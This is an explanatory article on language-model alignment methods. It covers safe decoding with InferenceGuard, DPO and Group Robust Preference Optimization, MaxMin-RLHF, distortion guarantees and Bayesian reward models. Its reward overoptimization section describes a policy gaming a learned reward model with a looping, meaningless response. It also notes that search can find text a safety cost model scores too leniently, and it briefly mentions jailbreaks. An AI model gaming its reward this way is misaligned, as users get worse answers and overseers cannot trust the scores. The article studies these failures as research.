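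The tests used a safety budget of 10 and the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which has 37,400 training and 3,400 test samples. Alpaca-7B had no safety training, while Beaver-7B-v3 did. The table shows how many responses stayed within budget. All the search methods in it used 128 candidates.

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 29.47% | 75.89% |
| Beam search with a fixed penalty on safety cost | 50.19% | 87.35% |
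| Beam search with the safety state | 58.89% | 97.36% |
| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.14% | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91.04% | 100% |

These are big improvements, and helpfulness scores also rose. But the average response took 71 seconds on Alpaca instead of 1.1, and 39 seconds on Beaver instead of 1.2.

The safety state accounts for only part of the gain. On Alpaca, replacing the fixed penalty with the safety state added 9 percentage points, while InferenceGuard's other changes to the search, mainly the retries, added another 29. The fixed penalty was also a fairly weak baseline, because Ji and colleagues mostly kept the multiplier at 5 rather than adjusting it until the constraint held.

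Alpaca's rate of 91.04% is far from "almost surely", since about 9% of its responses exceeded the budget, or roughly 300 if the test covered all 3,400 samples. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns an optimal policy. The actual search evaluates only a limited number of candidates, and after its last retry it continues even if all of them are over budget. Beaver's 100% is strong evidence that the violation rate on similar prompts is low, probably below 0.1%, but it was measured on only one dataset.

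The theorem's proof also requires safety costs that are never negative, yet InferenceGuard's reported average cost is −1.01 on Alpaca and −2.94 on Beaver. If negative scores count towards the running total, a harmless passage can restore budget used by a harmful one, and z can recover after falling below zero.

The biggest weakness is that the cost model guiding the search is also used to decide whether the final response counts as safe. A search through 128 candidates at a time will tend to find text that this model scores too leniently, and the safety rate can't reveal such errors. The rate can also be high when the responses are poor. When a baseline called ARGS chose tokens using the cost model, 98.4% of its Beaver responses stayed within budget, but its helpfulness score was 0.01 and the published examples are barely grammatical. Human ratings or an independent safety model would have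 been a better test. Ji and colleagues also leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, to future work.

The more recent *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee because it limits only the average safety cost. It uses a small set of prompts to find the Lagrange multiplier at which the average cost meets the limit. Average cost never rises as the multiplier grows, so a binary search can find the right value. When the method picks among complete responses, the multiplier matches the solution of the average-cost problem, but for token-by-token search it is only a rule of thumb. The calibration may also fail if users' prompts differ from the ones used to set the multiplier.

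## How can a language model be trained when preferences differ or are poorly measured?

InferenceGuard searches for responses that a reward model scores highly, and it takes those scores as given. The reward model is trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. If people disagree, a model that fits the average choice serves some of them badly. The reward model may also be wrong about responses unlike any in its training data. In 2024, Bou Ammar and co-authors published Group Robust Preference Optimization to address disagreement between groups, and a Bayesian reward model to address unreliable scores.

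### Training on human comparisons

A developer usually starts by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on examples of good responses. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

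Here x is the prompt, r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the reference model, which is the language model before this training. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

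*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. For any reward r, the policy that solves the RLHF problem gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r/β), where π_ref is the reference model. The reward therefore equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The loss for one comparison, with y₁ preferred and y₂ rejected, is

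loss = −log σ(βh), where h = log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)).

Before training, π equals π_ref, so h is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, h rises to 1.39. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

### What happens to a minority

Both procedures normally pool everyone's comparisons. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate users in two groups with different preferences, and trained a single reward model on all the users' comparisons. The table shows how often the reward model predicted each group's choices correctly.

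| Ratio of group sizes | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the reward model was useless to the smaller group once that group was outnumbered two to one. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the error. A reward model fitted to pooled data recovers the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size, so its error for a group must grow as the group's share shrinks or its preferences differ more from the others'.

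### How Group Robust Preference Optimization works

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, made two changes to DPO. They added a group label to each prompt, so the model can answer the same question differently for different groups. They also replaced the average loss with the loss of the group that is doing worst:

minimise over π [max over g of L_g(π)],

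where L_g is the average DPO loss on the comparisons from group g. Wasserstein robust reinforcement learning has the same structure, with the worst physics in place of the worst group.

The algorithm gives each group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Training alternates between raising the weights of groups with high losses and improving the language model on the weighted loss. In a simplified version, each update multiplies a group's weight by e^(step size × loss) and then rescales all the weights. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.9 and 0.3, and the step size is 1. The new weights are about 0.65 and 0.35. If the losses stay the same, a second update changes the weights to about 0.77 and 0.23.

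The actual algorithm draws a single comparison per step, picking the group in proportion to its share of the data. It then multiplies the loss and the gradient by N/N_g, the total number of comparisons divided by the group's own number. A group with a fifth of the data comes up in a fifth of the steps but counts five times as much each time. (The paper drops the minus sign from the DPO loss in places. Taken literally, that would shift weight towards the groups that are doing well.)

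The groups conflict less than they might because each prompt includes a group label, so the model can answer each group differently. Ramesh and colleagues show that if the policy is unrestricted, maximizing the worst group's reward in the reinforcement learning step gives the same policy as ordinary RLHF, because the best answer to one labelled prompt doesn't depend on the answers to others. Groups compete only because they share one model with limited capacity and training, and the group weights determine whose comparisons that model fits first.

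A high loss also doesn't always mean that the model serves a group badly. If a group's members split evenly on every question, no model can get the group's average loss below 0.69, while the loss for a unanimous group can approach zero. Training to reduce the highest group loss may then keep adding weight to the divided group without helping it.

### What the convergence proof covers

Ramesh and colleagues prove that after T steps, the expected worst-group loss is within a constant times 1/√T of its lowest achievable value. All else equal, the constant is five times larger if the smallest group supplies 1% of the data than if it supplies 25%.

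The proof assumes a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, which rules out most language-model training. It covers log-linear policies, where the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalising term. Tuning only the last layer of a language model gives a policy of this kind. The result applies to the average of the parameters over all T steps, but the published algorithm returns the final parameters.

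### Tests on artificial groups

The first experiments used log-linear policies, 300 comparisons and two artificial groups. Ramesh and colleagues tested three kinds of imbalance, with 20 random seeds each:

- **Size:** one group supplied 20% of the data and the other 80%.
- **Difficulty:** one group compared very different options, which makes its preferences easy to learn, and the other compared similar ones.
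- **Both:** the groups differed in size and in difficulty.

The main baseline was importance sampling, which weights each comparison in inverse proportion to its group's size. Importance sampling did nearly as well as the robust method when the groups differed only in size. When they also differed in difficulty, the robust method had a clearly lower worst-group loss, because importance sampling corrects only for size.

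The paper's summary that the robust methods "consistently surpass" the others is a little too strong. In an appendix, Ramesh and colleagues repeated the tests with other artificial features. In two of those tests, a robust variant with a squared loss overfitted. Its worst-group validation loss was lower than its ordinary counterpart's, but it chose worse actions. The robust version of DPO did best in those two tests.

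### The GlobalOpinionQA experiment

For the test on a real language model, Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used data from five countries: Nigeria (572 items), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on prompts that began "Opinion of people in" and named the country.

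They used identity preference optimization (IPO) instead of DPO. The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, so a model can become overconfident about a pair that appears only once in the data. The IPO loss, (h − 1/(2β))², sets a target of 1/(2β) for h.

Over five seeds, the robust version had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO, and its losses were more even across countries. The paper reports these results only in charts, which show worst-group accuracy between 65% and 80% for both methods. Groups 2 and 5 did worst before this stage of training, and their weights increased during it. If the numbering follows the paper's list of countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so the method would have been correcting for difficulty rather than a shortage of examples.

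The evidence is thin, though. Only a tenth of the items were used for testing, about 57 for Egypt and 71 for Japan, so a single item changes a country's accuracy by more than a percentage point. The comparison also omits importance sampling, the stronger baseline in the artificial tests. Training adjusted all layers of the model, so the convergence proof doesn't apply.

The design also treats each country as unanimous, even though the method is meant to protect minorities. The preferred response was always the country's most popular answer, and the rejected one was another option picked at random. If 51% of Nigerians choose one answer and 49% another, the model learns only that the first is right for Nigeria. The task is also closer to predicting survey results than to giving a person in Nigeria a helpful answer.

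Ramesh and colleagues name several limitations of their own. The method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. It may also lower average performance, so they propose a compromise:

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × worst-group loss.

In the artificial tests, raising χ from 0 to 1 lowered the worst-group loss and raised the average loss. The paper leaves open how to choose χ. The method requires each person's group to be known, and the paper suggests clustering or expert advice when it isn't.

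### Unknown and overlapping groups

MaxMin-RLHF doesn't need group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best explains that user's choices, refits the models and repeats. Reinforcement learning then trains one language model, always on the reward of the group that is currently worst off. Because the prompt doesn't include a group label, the model has to give answers that are acceptable to all groups.

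On one pair of simulated groups, the resulting model beat the untuned model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by one group's preferences and 60% judged by the other's. A model trained with a single reward model on a 10:1 mix scored 55.1% and 45.1%. But Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained MaxMin on evenly split users, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on a 1:1 mix, which scored 56.0% and 52.0%. The clustering was also easy, because the 60 simulated users came from two sharply different groups. Real users may not fall into such clear clusters, and *A-IPO* (2025), which proposes a method based on the intent behind a prompt, criticizes an earlier group-based method for relying heavily on an accurate division into groups.

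Group Relative Policy Optimization, the unrelated and much better-known method abbreviated "GRPO", judges each response relative to others in a group that the model generates together. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that this also favours dominant preferences when users' rewards differ. Their version compares each reward with past rewards from users with similar preferences, and they report faster learning and higher rewards.

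Minimizing the worst group's loss protects that group, but the other groups may still get worse answers than necessary. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) instead compare each group's welfare with the best that any fixed mix of responses could give that group. The ratio between the two is called distortion, and a distortion of 1 means that the group does as well as it would under its own best mix. Their algorithm bounds distortion for every group at once, even when people belong to several groups.

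Part of the remaining distortion comes from the comparisons themselves. A choice shows which response someone prefers but not by how much. Let b measure how reliably people choose the response they value more. With enough data, the guaranteed distortion approaches

(b/2) × (e^b + 1)/(e^b − 1),

which is about 1.08 for b = 1 and 2.07 for b = 4. No method can guarantee less if group membership carries no information about preferences. More consistent choices make the guarantee worse because they contain less information about strength of preference.

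In a test on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, the algorithm's worst-group distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a standard method that learns from the whole population and serves everyone the same mix. Picking a coffee at random scored 1.12, so the standard method was worse than random choice for the worst-off group. However, Brodkey and colleagues tested only small sets of fixed options and did not fine-tune a language model.

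### Reward overoptimization

Even if everyone agreed, a reward model would still be an imperfect measure of what people want. *Overoptimization* happens when responses score higher and higher on the learned reward while their true quality falls. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, an over-trained model produced a long loop of phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure quality". The learned reward model scored this response 7.1, while a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment, scored it −0.9.

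In the paper, Bou Ammar and his six coauthors address this by estimating how uncertain each score is and lowering the uncertain ones. SAMBA's leave-one-out measure serves a similar purpose by keeping the agent near situations for which it has data.

The method is called Laplace-LoRA. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's original weights and trains a small correction to them. Once the reward model is trained, the uncertainty estimate takes three steps:

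1. Measure how quickly the fit to the data gets worse as the LoRA weights move away from their trained values. If it gets worse quickly, the data determine the weights precisely. If it hardly changes, many other values would have fitted almost as well.
2. Turn this into a bell curve over the weights, whose covariance matrix Σ is the inverse of the measured curvature.
3. For each response, compute the gradient g, which records how strongly its score depends on each weight. The variance of the score is then Λ = gᵀΣg.

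If a model has one weight and a curvature of 25, the variance of the weight is 0.04. The standard deviation of the score is then 0.2 for a response with g = 1 and 2 for an unusual response with g = 10.

The penalized score is either r − k√Λ or r − kΛ, where k sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the ordinary response scores 3 and the unusual one 4. With the standard-deviation penalty, k√Λ, and k = 1, their scores become 2.8 and 2, so the ordinary response ranks higher.

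### The best-of-n experiment

Yang and colleagues tested the penalty with best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger n gives the reward model more chances to pick a response it overrates. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters and the learned reward model had 70 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training comparisons and judged the results. The language model wrote 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts.

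With the ordinary reward model, the gold score rose at first and then fell as n became large. The uncertainty penalty reduced this decline. Averaging several reward models also helped a great deal, and combining the average with the penalty helped further. The two penalties performed similarly, though the one based on variance may have been slightly better. The paper's conclusion also claims a benefit in RLHF, but the results section covers only best-of-n sampling.

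A gold model makes overoptimization measurable, but it also makes the problem simpler than it is with people, because the gold model is consistent and the learned model's errors come mostly from its small size and limited data. Laplace-LoRA estimates the uncertainty that comes from limited data. So if human raters reliably prefer long or flattering answers, a reward model can learn that bias with little estimated uncertainty, and the penalty won't remove it. Developers without a gold model also have no obvious way to choose k.

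### Later work on uncertain rewards

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) extends the approach from best-of-n sampling to policy training, using reward uncertainty estimated from several reward models or by prompting a language model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) returns to best-of-n sampling and subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each score, as Yang and colleagues did. Its tests include the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH-500, which have known correct answers and so need no gold reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a common framework for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models by accuracy and calibration (whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy).

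Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, address both differing preferences and overconfidence. Their reward model takes a few examples of someone's choices as input before it scores new responses, so it can adapt to a person or group without retraining. Its accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as the number of examples grew.

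For each pair of responses, the model estimates the probability that the person prefers the first and how much evidence supports that estimate. A penalty during training pulls the estimate towards 50%. If the first response always wins, the best estimate is 2/3 with a penalty weight of 1 and 11/12 with a weight of 0.1. Hong and colleagues reduce the weight as the number of examples grows, so the model can become more confident but never reaches certainty. They prove this for the best possible outputs on a single pair, which a trained network may not produce.
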